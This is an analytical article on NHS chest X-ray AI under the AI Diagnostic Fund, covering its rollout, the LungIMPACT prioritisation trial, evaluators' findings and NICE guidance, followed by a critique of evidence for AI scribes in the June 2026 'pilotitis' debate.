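Dedicated project managers made the clearest difference. They arranged meetings, kept track of deadlines and knew whom to ask for approval. Trusts without one gave the work to clinical or IT staff on top of their usual jobs, or relied on network staff who were covering several trusts. Kevin Herbert, the evaluation's health economist, told the Nuffield Trust that using non-specialists to run such a complex project had delayed the start in some places. Software may therefore get less use if a fund pays for it but leaves hospitals to find the people to install it.

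Six networks mentioned the value of clinical champions, meaning respected clinicians who understood AI and could get a project through their own hospital's procedures. Suppliers' staff also helped by joining planning meetings, often regularly, and working through the lists of risks with the hospitals. This help mattered most where a supplier had never connected its software to NHS systems.

NHS England circulated a template specification and answers to common questions, ran an online workshop and checked progress with the networks every week. More experienced networks shared the questions they had put to suppliers. Well-established networks found panel members more easily because they already had good relationships with the trusts.

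The researchers sorted their findings using the NASSS framework and concluded that the obstacles were largely the same as those facing other health technologies. The novelty of AI made these obstacles somewhat worse, since there was less guidance to follow and fewer people had experience with it.

### How the AI fits into reading an X-ray

Once a radiographer has taken an X-ray and the hospital's system has stored it, the software analyses it and produces a report. In the training the researchers watched, this report highlighted areas of interest on the image and showed the software's confidence level on a bar. Annalise.ai's product can identify up to 124 findings, according to a company study that Hughes cites.

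In a network that uses prioritisation, the software's result also determines the image's place in the queue. One network had three labels, "critical", "high" and "standard", and staff reported the critical images first. A radiologist or reporting radiographer then reads the image and completes an assessment before looking at the software's report and deciding whether they agree with it. If they disagree, the human interpretation takes precedence and staff follow the hospital's procedure for discrepancies.

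Depending on the result, the patient goes for more tests, is referred to another service or returns to the doctor who requested the X-ray. One network introduced standard codes for this step at the same time as the AI. Its code for a high suspicion of cancer called for a CT scan within 72 hours.

The software therefore sorts the images before anyone reads them, which can speed up some reports, and offers a check afterwards, which can catch something the reader missed. Most of the claims about turnaround times depend on the sorting. A minister quoted in Parallel Parliament's *X-Rays* (2025) was referring to the check when he called the tools a "second pair of eyes".

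Staff read the image first because people who see a computer's opinion beforehand may go along with it. Prioritisation weakens this protection a little, because a radiologist who opens an image marked "critical" already knows that the software has found something suspicious.

Hospitals can also adjust how suspicious an image must look before the software flags it. With a low threshold, fewer cancers should be missed, but more healthy people will be sent for CT scans, and CT capacity is limited. Ramsay and colleagues expected networks to change these thresholds in the early stages to keep demand under control. A change in the number of flagged images could then reflect different settings rather than different patients.

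The networks used the software in different ways. Nine of the ten in the study applied it to X-rays and one to CT scans. Nine used it to look for signs of cancer and eight to prioritise cases. Six also used it to look for other conditions, such as a collapsed lung or tuberculosis, and three to look for fractures. Five used it to check the position of nasogastric tubes, which carry food through the nose to the stomach and can do serious harm if they end up in a lung.

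These choices reflected local problems. Prioritisation mattered most to trusts with long backlogs, while the tube check mattered most to trusts that had recorded many incidents with misplaced tubes. Some networks concentrated on patients referred by GPs or outpatient clinics, while others included emergency patients. Three networks analysed images from patients of any age, and others set a minimum age of 16, 18 or 40. In seven networks, both radiologists and radiographers could see the results. One network showed them only to radiologists, and another showed them to all clinical staff, including nurse practitioners.

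A national total of X-rays read "with AI support" combines images that the software moved up the queue, images that it only checked afterwards, and perhaps some where the hospital mainly wanted to know whether a tube was in the right place.

### KPMG's account against the record

The researchers' findings support much of what Rob Dale said about the method in Civil Service World, most strongly on shared learning. The researchers saw networks exchanging documents and discussing obstacles at national meetings, and staff said this helped. KPMG adds that sharing sped up deployment. This is plausible, but every network had access to the same help, so there was no comparison group. Sharing worked better for buying the software than for approving it, because many trusts would only accept their own forms.

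Using imaging networks as the "building blocks" was a partial success. Running a dozen competitions was certainly less work than running 66 would have been. But once a supplier was chosen, most of the work went back to individual trusts, which had to connect, approve and test the software themselves. Networks that had already standardised their IT or had long-standing relationships with their trusts benefited more, and the fund could not create those advantages in a few months.

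NHS England chose its measures at the start, as Dale advised others to do, and would not release a network's money without baseline data. Many pilots are less strict. But seven networks had difficulty supplying the data. Several measures combined data from separate systems that many trusts could not link automatically, so staff had to spend extra time linking them. Networks with a central data system or their own analyst found this easier.

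Sherlaw-Johnson told the Nuffield Trust he was surprised by how poorly equipped many trusts were to monitor the software's effects, and that their ability to do so had apparently played no part in deciding which sites received money. NHS England seems to have required the data without first checking which trusts could produce it.

Even with complete baselines, the effect of the AI would have been hard to isolate, because some networks were making other changes at the same time, such as to their reporting codes, their IT and how they shared out the reading. Ramsay and colleagues found that some of these changes were already reducing backlogs and turnaround times before the AI was in use.

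Early plans for informing patients fell short of Dale's wish that the information always be available. In 2024, four networks intended to use posters, leaflets or the media, and one was considering contacting patients directly. Another planned to tell only patients who asked, and two had no plans to inform patients. Many plans were unfinished, so practice may have improved since.

### Did the fund avoid pilots?

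The researchers call the fund "a large, funded pilot", despite KPMG's claim that it avoided small trials. The Nuffield Trust's *Infographic* (2026) still described it as a pilot nearly three years after the launch. The plan for the second phase of the evaluation, *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics* (Ramsay, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2025), also treats the programme as "major system change", a term for coordinated reform across many organisations.

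The fund avoided the most wasteful part of pilotitis, which would have been asking 66 trusts to run their own short trials and then decide separately whether to continue. It could do this partly because others had already run trials. According to Parallel Parliament, ministers put spending on testing and evaluation through the AI in Health and Care Award at £113 million, more than five times the size of the fund. Annalise.ai said in 2024 that its software had been in clinical use at several NHS sites over the previous two years. The fund is therefore better evidence for following pilots with proper funding than for skipping pilots.

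The trusts took many of the same steps as in a careful pilot. Hospitals tested the software in shadow mode, gave it to a few people first or started with one group of patients. But they did so as the first stage of regular use, with a contract already in place.

The researchers used the word "pilot" when listing the limits of their study, because they were concerned that the lessons might not apply to hospitals that buy AI without a financial incentive. The trusts in the fund had a grant, a national team and weekly meetings, and many still took more than a year longer than planned. A hospital acting alone would face the same outdated IT and the same approvals with less help. In June 2026 ministers promised central money for the remaining trusts, so most hospitals in England have yet to show whether they would buy the software without that funding.

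## What chest X-ray AI changed for patients: the results of March 2026

Until March 2026, most of the published evidence on the AI Diagnostic Fund was about how hospitals bought and installed the software. Two sets of results on patients' care came out that month. On 16 March, the researchers evaluating the fund reported their findings from hospitals where the software was in use. On 24 March, *Nature Medicine* published LungIMPACT, a randomised trial in which NHS hospitals switched AI prioritisation on for some days and off for others. The trial was not part of the fund, but most of the fund's networks had also chosen to use AI prioritisation.

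### How the trial worked

A chest X-ray can make a doctor suspect lung cancer but cannot confirm it. The usual next step is a CT scan, which gives a much more detailed picture. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues tested whether moving suspicious X-rays to the front of the reporting queue would get people to a CT scan and a diagnosis sooner.

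ISRCTN's *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023), the trial's public registration, describes the method. Every X-ray was analysed by qXR, software that some NHS trusts already used. On days with prioritisation, qXR sent an alert to the department's work list whenever it classified an image as abnormal, so that staff could report that image first. On the other days it sent no alerts, and staff reported images in the normal order. The person writing the report had access to the software's findings on all days.

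The researchers compared AI that reorders the queue with AI that does not. They did not compare using AI with not using it, so their main results cannot show whether the software is worth having as a check on the human reader.

Days were randomly assigned to have prioritisation on or off. It was on for five weekdays in each fortnight, according to *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, an interview study that ran alongside the trial. Unlike in a before-and-after comparison, any other change at the hospitals, such as a new radiologist or a broken scanner, should have affected both kinds of day about equally.

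The researchers had hoped to include 150,000 X-rays from eight trusts in a year. They ended up with 97,731 from five trusts, after extending recruitment by eight months to the end of 2024. They dropped 4,405 because of problems with the data or the randomisation, which left 93,326. All the patients were adults whose GPs had requested the X-ray.

By late November 2024 the trial had nearly 72,000 X-rays, and 33,105 of them came from one trust, Leicester's hospitals, Carey reported at the time in *Chest x-ray AI triage can improve lung cancer CT routing*. The results therefore depend heavily on how quickly Leicester could scan people and see them in clinic. Still, this is by far the largest randomised test of the idea, and NHS England helped to pay for it.

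### Thirteen hours out of 53 days

University College London Hospitals (UCLH), which led the trial, announced that prioritisation cut the typical time to a radiologist's report from 47 hours to 34 (UCLH, 2026). After the radiologist's report, the two groups looked almost the same.

| Median time to | Prioritisation on | Prioritisation off |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| Any CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
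| CT scan, among those done within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| Fast-tracked CT scan for suspected cancer | 6 days | 7 days |
| Urgent lung cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| Start of treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

None of the differences below the first row was statistically significant, so they could easily be due to chance. Prioritisation also did not change how advanced the cancers were at diagnosis.

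This is less surprising given that a saving of 13 hours is about 1% of the typical 53-day wait for a CT scan. If all 13 hours had carried through to the scan, the wait would have dropped to about 52 and a half days.

A 1% saving is too small for even this trial to detect. Woznitza and colleagues compared the groups using geometric means, a kind of average that a few very long waits distort less. The average time to CT was 3% shorter with prioritisation (ratio 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.02). The data fit anything from 7% shorter to 2% longer, so a small gain is still possible but a large one is very unlikely.

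The evidence on diagnosis is less precise because only 558 people, or 0.6% of those X-rayed, turned out to have lung cancer. The interval for time to diagnosis runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, roughly a week in either direction. Prioritisation did not speed up diagnosis in this trial, but the result does not rule out that it saves some patients a few days.

The typical wait of 53 days for a CT scan covers everyone who was scanned, not only people with cancer. The researchers counted 13,347 CT scans, about one for every seven X-rays, and only 2,766 took place within a fortnight. Many of the rest were presumably routine or had little to do with the X-ray. This would explain why people with cancer were typically diagnosed after about 45 days, sooner than the typical patient had a scan.

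The people scanned within a fortnight are probably a better guide to urgent cases. Their median wait was eight days in both groups, and 13 hours would be about 7% of that. A half-day difference can be lost when hospitals record dates but not times, so a little of the saving may have persisted undetected.

The 13-hour figure may also make prioritisation look slightly more effective than it is. Reports took about two days, so images from days with and without prioritisation were probably waiting in the same queue. A flagged image from a day with prioritisation could then overtake images from a day without it, shortening waits in one group and lengthening them in the other. If a hospital prioritised every day, there would be no second group for flagged images to overtake.

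### Where the hours went

Nick Woznitza, the consultant radiographer who ran the trial, said "the bottleneck isn't the reporting". After the report, someone has to tell the patient, book the CT scan and find a clinic appointment. Specialists from several fields then agree on the diagnosis and treatment at a multidisciplinary meeting.

If a hospital can scan 20 people a week after suspicious X-rays and already has 40 waiting, the next person will wait about two weeks. If radiologists start reporting every suspicious X-ray half a day sooner, everyone joins the queue half a day earlier, but the hospital still scans only 20 people a week. The forty-first person still gets the forty-first slot, and spends the half day saved on reporting waiting for the scan instead. Similarly, if the specialists meet on Thursdays, they will discuss a result no sooner if it is ready on Tuesday morning rather than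 Tuesday night.

England's standard for lung cancer care, the National Optimal Lung Cancer Pathway, calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, and ideally on the same day. UCLH counted 172 same-day scans in the trial and 477 within 72 hours. It compared those numbers with all of the roughly 93,000 X-rays, which overstates the failure because most X-rays are not suspicious. But even among the 2,766 scans done within two weeks, only about one in six met the 72-hour standard.

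The original idea was to do more than move images up a list. According to ISRCTN, a patient X-rayed on a day with prioritisation might wait in the department while a radiographer checked the software's result, then have a CT scan before going home. For that to work, the check has to take minutes. Prioritisation cut the typical reporting time from 47 hours to 34, but the patient had still left before the report was ready. The report would have had to arrive during the visit for its speed to change what happened next.

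Woznitza and colleagues concluded that chest X-ray AI "should not include worklist prioritization" for X-rays that UK GPs request while the rest of the pathway stays as it is now.

A hospital that already runs prioritisation could accept the result and still hesitate over the advice, because leaving the software on is easy and a report half a day sooner is a small benefit. But moving some images forward pushes others back, and hospitals have to set up and check the codes that do the sorting. For a hospital that has not yet installed the software, the trial is a good reason to leave prioritisation out of the plan for GP patients.

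This matters for the fund because eight of the ten networks the evaluators studied were using AI to prioritise. In July 2026, nearly four months after the trial came out, the KPMG article in Civil Service World still described the technology as helping to "prioritise and triage" and did not mention the trial.

### The cancers that only the AI flagged

Among people diagnosed with lung cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 38 days when both the software and the radiologist had judged the X-ray abnormal, and 177 days when both had judged it normal. X-rays miss about one in five lung cancers, so some of these delays were unavoidable.

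In 53 patients, almost one in ten of those with cancer, the AI flagged an abnormality and the radiologist's report did not. They waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis. If someone had acted on the flag and these patients had then been diagnosed as quickly as those whose X-rays both the AI and the radiologist judged abnormal, they would have had their diagnosis about 68 days sooner. That is over 100 times the reporting time saved by prioritisation. The estimate is probably too high, because a tumour that is hard to see may take longer to diagnose even when someone acts on the flag. UCLH said that some of the 53 might have been diagnosed earlier and that the group needed urgent investigation.

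Access to AI was not enough for the NHS to catch these 53 cancers. The trial gave the software's findings to the person writing the report on every day of the study, but the reports in these cases still recorded nothing abnormal. The reader may have dismissed the software's flag or never looked at it. The flag may also have been for something harmless elsewhere on the image, since the software can flag an X-ray as abnormal without finding the tumour.

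Radiologists had good reason to dismiss many flags. The AI and the radiologist's report disagreed on 28,261 X-rays, or 30.3% of the total, which is more than 500 disagreements for each of the 53 cancers. Expert readers reviewed the disagreements and found something that needed action in 6,750, just under a quarter. In some of these cases the radiologist may have been right and the software wrong, so the figure is not a count of radiologists' mistakes.

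To catch such cancers, a hospital could have a second person check the X-ray whenever the AI and the report disagreed. On the trial's figures, that would mean rereading three in ten X-rays, in departments that bought the software partly because they were short of readers. Rereading only the X-rays where the AI suspected cancer would be much less work. Either way, the benefit would depend on the hospital having a rule for disagreements and the staff to follow it, as well as on the quality of the software.

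It would also depend on the product. In a 2026 comparison of commercial tools by Maiter and colleagues, covered in EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models*, some tools found more tumours than radiologists did, but often with many more false alarms. Different tools tended to flag different patients, so the researchers warned against treating them as interchangeable. The number of extra cancers qXR flagged is therefore a poor guide to how many would be found with Annalise.ai's product, which the largest group of the fund's networks chose. The result on prioritisation should apply better to other products, because patients face the same wait for a scanner whichever company's software raises the alert.

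On this evidence, the software looks more promising for checking for missed cancers than for sorting the queue. Nobody has yet shown that this use helps patients, and LungIMPACT could not have shown it, because readers had the AI's findings in both groups. Testing it would require a trial in which only some readers have those findings.

### What the national evaluators found

The second phase of the fund's own evaluation looked at AI in daily use. *Mixed-methods Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics (Phase 2)* (Ramsay, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to study three trusts closely, each from a different imaging network, and up to nine more through documents and interviews with local leaders. At the three main trusts, the researchers aimed to interview up to 32 staff and 18 patients or carers. They would also take data from the hospitals' own systems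 and build an economic model of the steps from X-ray to diagnosis.

The researchers expected gaps in the evidence from the start. Imaging records often did not link to records of later tests and treatment, and a study lasting about a year was too short to show whether more patients survived. The hospitals also chose when and how to use the software, and without random allocation it was hard to separate the software's effects from other influences.

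Three of the evaluators told the Nuffield Trust in an interview that, where they could measure it, the AI had prioritised about 90% of the images that turned out to be highly suspicious for cancer. That is encouraging, but it leaves about one in ten such images in the ordinary queue, where other patients' flagged images could overtake them. A hospital would also want to know how many unsuspicious images the AI prioritised, because software that prioritised every image would score 100%.

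X-rays showing suspected cancer were more likely than less urgent ones to have a report within 24 hours, so the hospitals' queues were working as intended. This comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from AI, because doctors already mark some X-ray requests as urgent.

The other effects varied widely. Some trusts reported a rise in the number of people having follow-up, and others a fall. Chris Sherlaw-Johnson said the reason was unclear but could include existing backlogs, differences in staffing and the steps trusts had taken to manage the AI's risks. For example, one trust sent much of its reading to an outside company, while others did most of it themselves.

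He also said that outcomes were better at trusts without serious shortages of CT capacity. With so few trusts this could be a coincidence, but it fits the LungIMPACT result well. A faster X-ray report can lead to a faster CT scan if the scanner has free slots, but otherwise the patient still has to wait for the scan.

The evaluators found that overall costs were lower with AI than in the period just before it, and that patients' health was slightly better. Kevin Herbert called this almost the ideal result. But the health gain, which he measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), was "negligible". One QALY is a year of life in full health. On these figures, the case for the software is almost entirely that it saves money without harming anyone. That is a respectable reason to buy it, but ministers have given a different one.

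The saving is uncertain because it comes from a before-and-after comparison and the cost data were incomplete. The trusts had to work out their installation costs afterwards, which left notable gaps that make the software look cheaper than it is. Herbert thought the recorded costs were modest for a radiology department, though he said many departments had little money or staff to spare.

The trusts' own monitoring data were often too weak to settle these questions, and Sherlaw-Johnson called them "a bit hit and miss". Hospitals need the data for safety as well as research, because a tool can become less accurate if the scanners or the patients change. Any benefit also depends on the supplier staying in business, and one trust lost its tool when the supplier went bankrupt.

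Staff and patients were generally positive. Staff valued help with prioritising and the reassurance of a second opinion, and Angus Ramsay said their enthusiasm surprised him most. However, a trial soon showed that prioritisation made no measurable difference to lung cancer patients. Staff can judge fairly well whether a tool makes their own work easier, but they are badly placed to notice whether it shortens a six-week wait that happens mostly in other departments.

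Nuffield Trust's one-page summary, *AI chest imaging in the NHS (an evaluation)* (2026), says the software shows promise for wider use but calls for a better understanding of what it does for patients.

### Testing the fall from eight days to four

Neither set of results contains the figures NHS England and ministers used that summer, when they said the wait for a report on abnormal X-rays had fallen from about eight days to four.

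Quinn, in *AI rollout in NHS to increase*, reported for the radio station LBC that the government based those figures on data from 25 trusts. That is fewer than four in ten of the trusts in the fund. The data probably came from the "benefits metrics" that every trust had to send to NHS England, though neither ministers nor KPMG confirmed this. If the 25 were the trusts that supplied complete figures, they may also have been better organised and might have reduced their backlogs anyway.

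The results also compare hospitals only before and after they introduced AI. Without a comparison group that didn't use AI, the software's effect can't be separated from the effects of the networks' other changes. Some of the improvement may also be regression to the mean, if some trusts applied for the money because their backlogs were unusually bad.

NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Dataset Annual Statistical Release 2024/25* (2025) provides an independent but rough check. It covers 23.5 million X-rays in the year to March 2025. The median time from X-ray to report was one day, as it had been in every year since 2012/13. It was also one day in every month of 2024/25, while the fund's trusts were starting to use AI.

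The official median neither confirms nor contradicts the fund's average of four or five days. The official dataset covers X-rays of every part of the body, many of them from emergency departments, where reports are quick. The two numbers may also be different kinds of average. If six of ten X-rays get a report the next day and the others take 6, 10, 13 and 15 days, the mean wait is five days and the median is one. If the department then cuts the four longer waits to 5, 8, 10 and 11 days, the mean drops to four days and the median stays at one. The official median does suggest that a wait of eight days was never typical of NHS X-rays in general.

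At the trial's five trusts, the median wait for a report on a GP's chest X-ray was 47 hours without prioritisation. If abnormal cases at some trusts did wait eight days on average, those trusts had either a much worse backlog than the trial hospitals or some very late reports that raised the average. Clearing very late reports is worth doing. The NHS's limit for any imaging report is 28 days, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament (2025), and the number of reports that exceed it would be more informative than an average.

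The figures that Dale and ministers gave do not compare trusts in the fund with trusts outside it over the same months. That would be a fairer test, and anyone could run it using the turnaround times that NHS England already publishes every quarter for each hospital organisation. The published breakdowns do not separate abnormal X-rays from normal ones, so the comparison could not check the eight-to-four figure itself, but it would show whether hospitals with AI had improved more than the others.

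### How both results can be right

The fund's figures are consistent with the trial, as both describe faster reports. The fund's trusts may have gained more because they started from longer waits, and some of their gain may have come from changes other than AI. Unlike the fund's figures, the trial also covers what happened after the report.

The only randomised evidence on whether the tools help patients start treatment sooner shows no effect. People in the trial started treatment after a median of 76 days with prioritisation and 72.5 days without it. This conflicts with the UK government's announcement of June 2026, in which the digital government minister, Ian Murray, said that an answer in four days instead of eight meant four fewer days of uncertainty and "a much quicker path to treatment or reassurance". The announcement also said the tools should help more patients start treatment within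 62 days of a GP's referral, the national target.

Four days is much longer than 13 hours, and the trial does not show that a four-day saving would also disappear. It would be about 7% of the trial's typical wait for a CT scan. Patients might get most of that saving at a hospital with spare CT slots and none of it at a hospital without them. To find out, somebody would have to compare the time to diagnosis at the fund's trusts with the time at similar trusts without AI.

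### What NICE recommends

NICE, which advises the NHS on what to use, published its guidance on these tools on 28 September 2023, three months after ministers announced the fund. It called for more research on 14 products, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Doubts cast over clinical use of AI to analyze chest x-rays*. The 14 included qXR and Annalise.ai's tool.

The guidance, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer*, covers adults whose GPs have sent them for an X-ray. It is an "early value assessment", in which NICE considers whether the NHS should have early access to a promising product while researchers collect more evidence. NICE recommended that hospitals get the software only through research, the company or NHS money from outside core budgets. Hospitals already using it could continue only as part of a proper evaluation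 and with a clinician also reviewing the images.

NICE wanted evidence on whether the tools saved time and resources, whether they caused harm, how well they worked for different groups of patients and how easy they were to use. It expected much of this to come from the fund. NICE noted that the winning trusts would evaluate the tools in service, alongside a national data collection, to fill the gaps.

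NICE had still not changed its recommendations by June 2026, three months after the trial. It last reviewed the guidance in February 2025. It has removed one product that is no longer sold in the UK and renumbered the document HTG696. NICE's policy is to review its guidance when new evidence seems likely to change its advice, and LungIMPACT appears to qualify, at least on prioritisation.

The fund fits the guidance reasonably well. It was a ring-fenced grant, clinicians still reported every image, and there was a national evaluation, though many trusts struggled to supply the data. But once the grant runs out, a trust that paid for the software from its ordinary budget to read X-rays requested by GPs would be going beyond what NICE has recommended. Ministers also went beyond NICE's recommendations when they called the technology "proven" in June 2026.

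### The best case for the programme

Supporters of the programme can fairly argue that time to a cancer diagnosis is a narrow test. More than 99% of the X-rays in the trial did not lead to a lung cancer diagnosis, and for most of those patients the main thing the hospital could offer was a quick answer. Paula Chadwick, who runs the Roy Castle Lung Cancer Foundation, said in the government's announcement that faster results reduce anxiety and uncertainty. The trial's registered outcomes did not include anxiety, so its results cannot refute her claim.

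Prioritisation is poorly suited to giving patients a quick all-clear, though, because it moves flagged X-rays ahead of normal ones. Patients with normal X-rays would benefit if the AI made reporting faster overall, as the fall from five days to four in the fund's figures for all cases might suggest, but reordering the queue cannot do that alone. Patients also keep worrying until someone tells them the result, and Woznitza listed telling the patient among the steps that cause delays.

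Hospitals also use the software for more than finding lung cancer in GP patients. Some of the fund's networks run it on emergency patients, or use it to find collapsed lungs and misplaced feeding tubes. A collapsed lung can be dangerous within hours, and the patient is already in the hospital, so the time saved may not be lost waiting for a series of later appointments. Woznitza and colleagues were right to limit their advice to X-rays from primary care, because the argument for prioritising emergency images, though sensible, needs its own evidence.

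Relief for staff is also a benefit, even if it doesn't shorten patients' waits. Sherlaw-Johnson added that a hospital that copes well today may see little improvement from AI but benefit from it later if demand keeps rising. That is possible, although hiring another reporting radiographer could also help with rising demand.

The strongest reply is that the software could do far more if hospitals changed what happens after it raises an alert. The trial's researchers make this argument, and want a suspicious X-ray to trigger a CT booking, a clinical review and a specialist referral automatically, before the patient leaves the department. David Baldwin, the trial's chief investigator, said this would need better coordination, more resources and a commitment to same-day action. When she welcomed the government's investment in June, Michelle Mitchell, the chief executive of Cancer Research UK,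 said AI could speed up diagnosis only with enough staff, enough capacity and well-designed pathways.

Such a redesign would probably help patients, but it is less clear how much of the benefit would come from AI. The software can analyse an image within minutes at any time of day, which few departments could manage with staff alone, so it may be what makes a same-day service practical. But a hospital that kept CT slots free and had a radiographer check each X-ray on the spot might get most of the benefit without buying software. Woznitza and colleagues asked for research to separate the effect of the AI from that of changing the pathway. A trial could do this by giving every hospital the redesigned pathway and only some the software.

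## The June 2026 calls to stop piloting, and how much evidence is enough

On 10 June 2026, senior NHS digital leaders told NHS ConfedExpo, a health service conference in Manchester, that hospitals should stop repeating AI pilots. They mainly meant ambient voice technology, AI that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note or letter. Digital Health's *NHS leaders call time on AI pilots and demand national scaling* (2026) reported that panellists called the habit "pilotitis", a month before KPMG's article. Shankar Sridharan, NHS England's national clinical lead for AI, said continuing to pilot the technology was "nuts" and asked, "How much evidence is enough?"

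Helen Balsdon, NHS England's chief nursing information officer, asked when a pilot becomes a "test of change" that an organisation starts to copy. She thought pilots mostly helped staff get to know a new tool. Kate Warriner of Alder Hey Children's hospital in Liverpool described what can follow a pilot. Software now drafts almost 90% of Alder Hey's outpatient letters, and it is live at seven trusts in Cheshire and Merseyside.

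The case for stopping depends on four claims:

- Studies have already shown that the technology brings a benefit.
- Hospitals that were not in those studies can expect the same benefit.
- Another pilot would teach the NHS very little.
- Patients lose out while hospitals wait.

Sridharan's evidence for the benefit was a study led by Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London where he is a consultant cardiologist. He was also on the project team, so he knows the study well but was judging his own work.

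### What the Great Ormond Street study measured

The hospital's innovation unit tested one product, made by the London company Tortus, at nine sites between May 2024 and April 2025. At five of the sites, observers sat in the consulting room and timed what each clinician did, first for about ten patients without the software and then for about ten with it (GOSH DRIVE, *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The main analysis covers 104 clinicians and 2,095 appointments.

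The median share of an appointment that clinicians spent on "direct care" rose from 70.0% to 86.5%, and the typical appointment shortened from 18.4 minutes to 16.9. The two figures Sridharan's supporters quote most, 23.5% more direct patient time and 8.2% shorter appointments, come from these changes.

The first of those figures is the relative rise in the share of each appointment spent on direct care, and the appointments themselves became shorter. Direct care rose from roughly 12.9 minutes per appointment to 14.6, an increase of about 13%. NHS England (2026) therefore overstated the gain when it announced in January that the technology had "been proven" to let clinicians spend nearly a quarter more time with patients.

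The study also defined direct care narrowly, as talking to or examining the patient without doing anything else, so typing while listening did not count. Software that takes away the typing will raise this score almost automatically. Patients may well value a doctor's full attention, but their satisfaction was high before the software arrived and did not change significantly. However, only about a third of patients and carers completed the survey when doctors worked without the software, and about a quarter when they used it.

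The researchers strengthened the design by comparing each clinician with themselves and by using outside observers, which is more reliable than asking people how much time they think they saved. But they did not assign the software at random. The clinicians had volunteered, and all of them used it second, after they had become used to being watched. The timings also left out work done after the patient had gone, which is when many clinicians would check and correct the draft. In surveys, clinicians said they were happier with the time and effort this work took, but one interviewee had kept editing the AI's summary to fit an old template and doubted that the software had saved any time.

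The best-supported benefit may be to staff. Clinicians' scores for mental effort and stress fell significantly, and several interviewees said they went home less worried about what they had forgotten to write down.

NHS England's announcement referred to more than 17,000 patient encounters. Of the 17,452 in total, 16,384 took place outside the observed clinics, with no observer in the room to time the appointment. These encounters show that staff were willing to use the software, and two of the unobserved sites collected their own figures on speed.

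Ministers had not waited for the final results. In April 2025, the last month of data collection, the UK government's *AI doctors’ assistant to speed up appointments a ‘gamechanger’* used interim figures to promote the technology and published guidance encouraging hospitals and GP surgeries to use it.

### Mistakes in the notes

The study did not measure whether the notes were accurate. The team had tried to score their quality in an earlier, smaller phase, but the scorers disagreed so much that the scores were of little use. The team then dropped the scoring and asked clinicians for their opinions.

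Those opinions were mixed. Some clinicians said the software had recorded details about medicines that they themselves had forgotten. Others had seen it invent diagnoses or record something the patient said as the clinician's recommendation. They said such inventions, known as hallucinations, were rare. They complained more often that the software left out negatives, such as a patient having no weight loss, which doctors record because they help to rule out serious illness. It also worked less well with patients who spoke limited English or used a lot of slang.

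Researchers elsewhere have found similar problems. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* covers a 16-week trial in Australian outpatient clinics, where clinicians accepted 58% of the AI's notes unchanged. Some notes contained invented or incorrect content, though staff and patients were generally positive. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, GPs had to review every summary, and the software often missed non-verbal cues.

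Healthwatch England, the patients' watchdog, began looking into AI scribes after people told its local branches about mistakes in their records (*What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?*, 2026). It found that the software was getting drug names and diagnoses wrong, according to Stanciuc's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026), which also says that 27 products were in use and none was regulated as a medical device. The claim about regulation cannot be true of every product, because GOSH DRIVE records that Tortus obtained medical device accreditation.

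These reports do not give an error rate. Clinicians also make mistakes in their own notes, so a fair test would compare the AI's error rate with theirs. The AI's errors can be measured, since Tortus's chief executive has published a method for doing so (Pimenta, 2025, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*).

Another small pilot would be a poor way to find the worst errors. Suppose one note in 500 contains a dangerous mistake that the clinician fails to spot. A pilot with 200 consultations would probably include none, while a hospital using the software for 10,000 consultations a month would have about 20 each month. Sridharan's case on safety is therefore stronger than his critics might expect, provided that hospitals keep checking samples of notes after rollout.

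### From 24 clinicians to 9,259 patients a day

The largest claim for the technology comes from St George's Hospital in south London, which had the only emergency department in the study. The hospital said the software had saved each emergency clinician 47 minutes per shift, enough to see one more patient.

Twenty-four clinicians there used the software. Their documentation time fell from about 12 minutes per patient to about six, a difference of roughly 47 minutes over a shift of eight patients. According to the department's own logs, they also saw more patients per shift, an average of 10.4, up from 9.1. This is better evidence than the minutes alone, because it suggests that staff used the time to treat people. But it is a before-and-after comparison, and the number of patients a doctor sees in a shift also depends on how many arrive and how ill they are.

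The York Health Economics Consortium used these results to estimate the effect of giving the software to every emergency doctor in England. It estimated that 11,055 full-time-equivalent doctors would see 9,259 extra patients a day, or about 0.84 each. That is close to the St George's result of one extra patient per shift, reduced by a fifth because the economists assumed that doctors could reuse only 80% of the time they saved.

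The daily total assumes that all 11,055 doctors work a shift every day of the year. The economists' annual figures assume 220 shifts per doctor, which would make the average about 5,600 extra attendances a day. The estimate also assumes that doctors across the country would gain as much as 24 volunteers did at one hospital. The economists warned about this, and said that how much of the saved time went to patients would depend on staffing, shift patterns and local pressures.

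An emergency department treats the people who come to it, so faster doctors would mainly shorten waits. Even the figure of 5,600 should therefore not be read as a forecast of extra patients. Shorter waits would be worth having, but many patients also wait for a scan or a bed, which note-writing software cannot supply. Saving half a day on X-ray reports made no measurable difference to when lung cancer patients were diagnosed, and time saved on notes could similarly fail to shorten waits.

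The economists valued the extra capacity at £658 million a year and the time saved on documentation at £176 million. Adding the two would count the same time twice, since doctors would see the extra patients in the time they saved on paperwork. Neither sum is money a hospital could cut from its budget.

### Whether the savings carry over

Results from other places vary a great deal.

| Setting | How the saving was measured | Result with the software |
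|---|---|---|
| Five London sites (GOSH DRIVE) | Observers, before and after | Typical appointment 1.5 minutes shorter |
| St George's emergency department (GOSH DRIVE) | Hospital data, before and after | About 6 minutes less documentation per patient |
| GP surgeries (*Ambient scribe in general practice*) | Observers, before and after | 42.7 seconds less documentation per patient; appointments no shorter |

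A pilot in Leicestershire and Northamptonshire had the largest time saving. IT Brief UK reported that clinicians there spent eight minutes less per patient on documentation after clinic, about 11 times the saving in the GP study. It also reported that letters went out the same day instead of taking two or three days.

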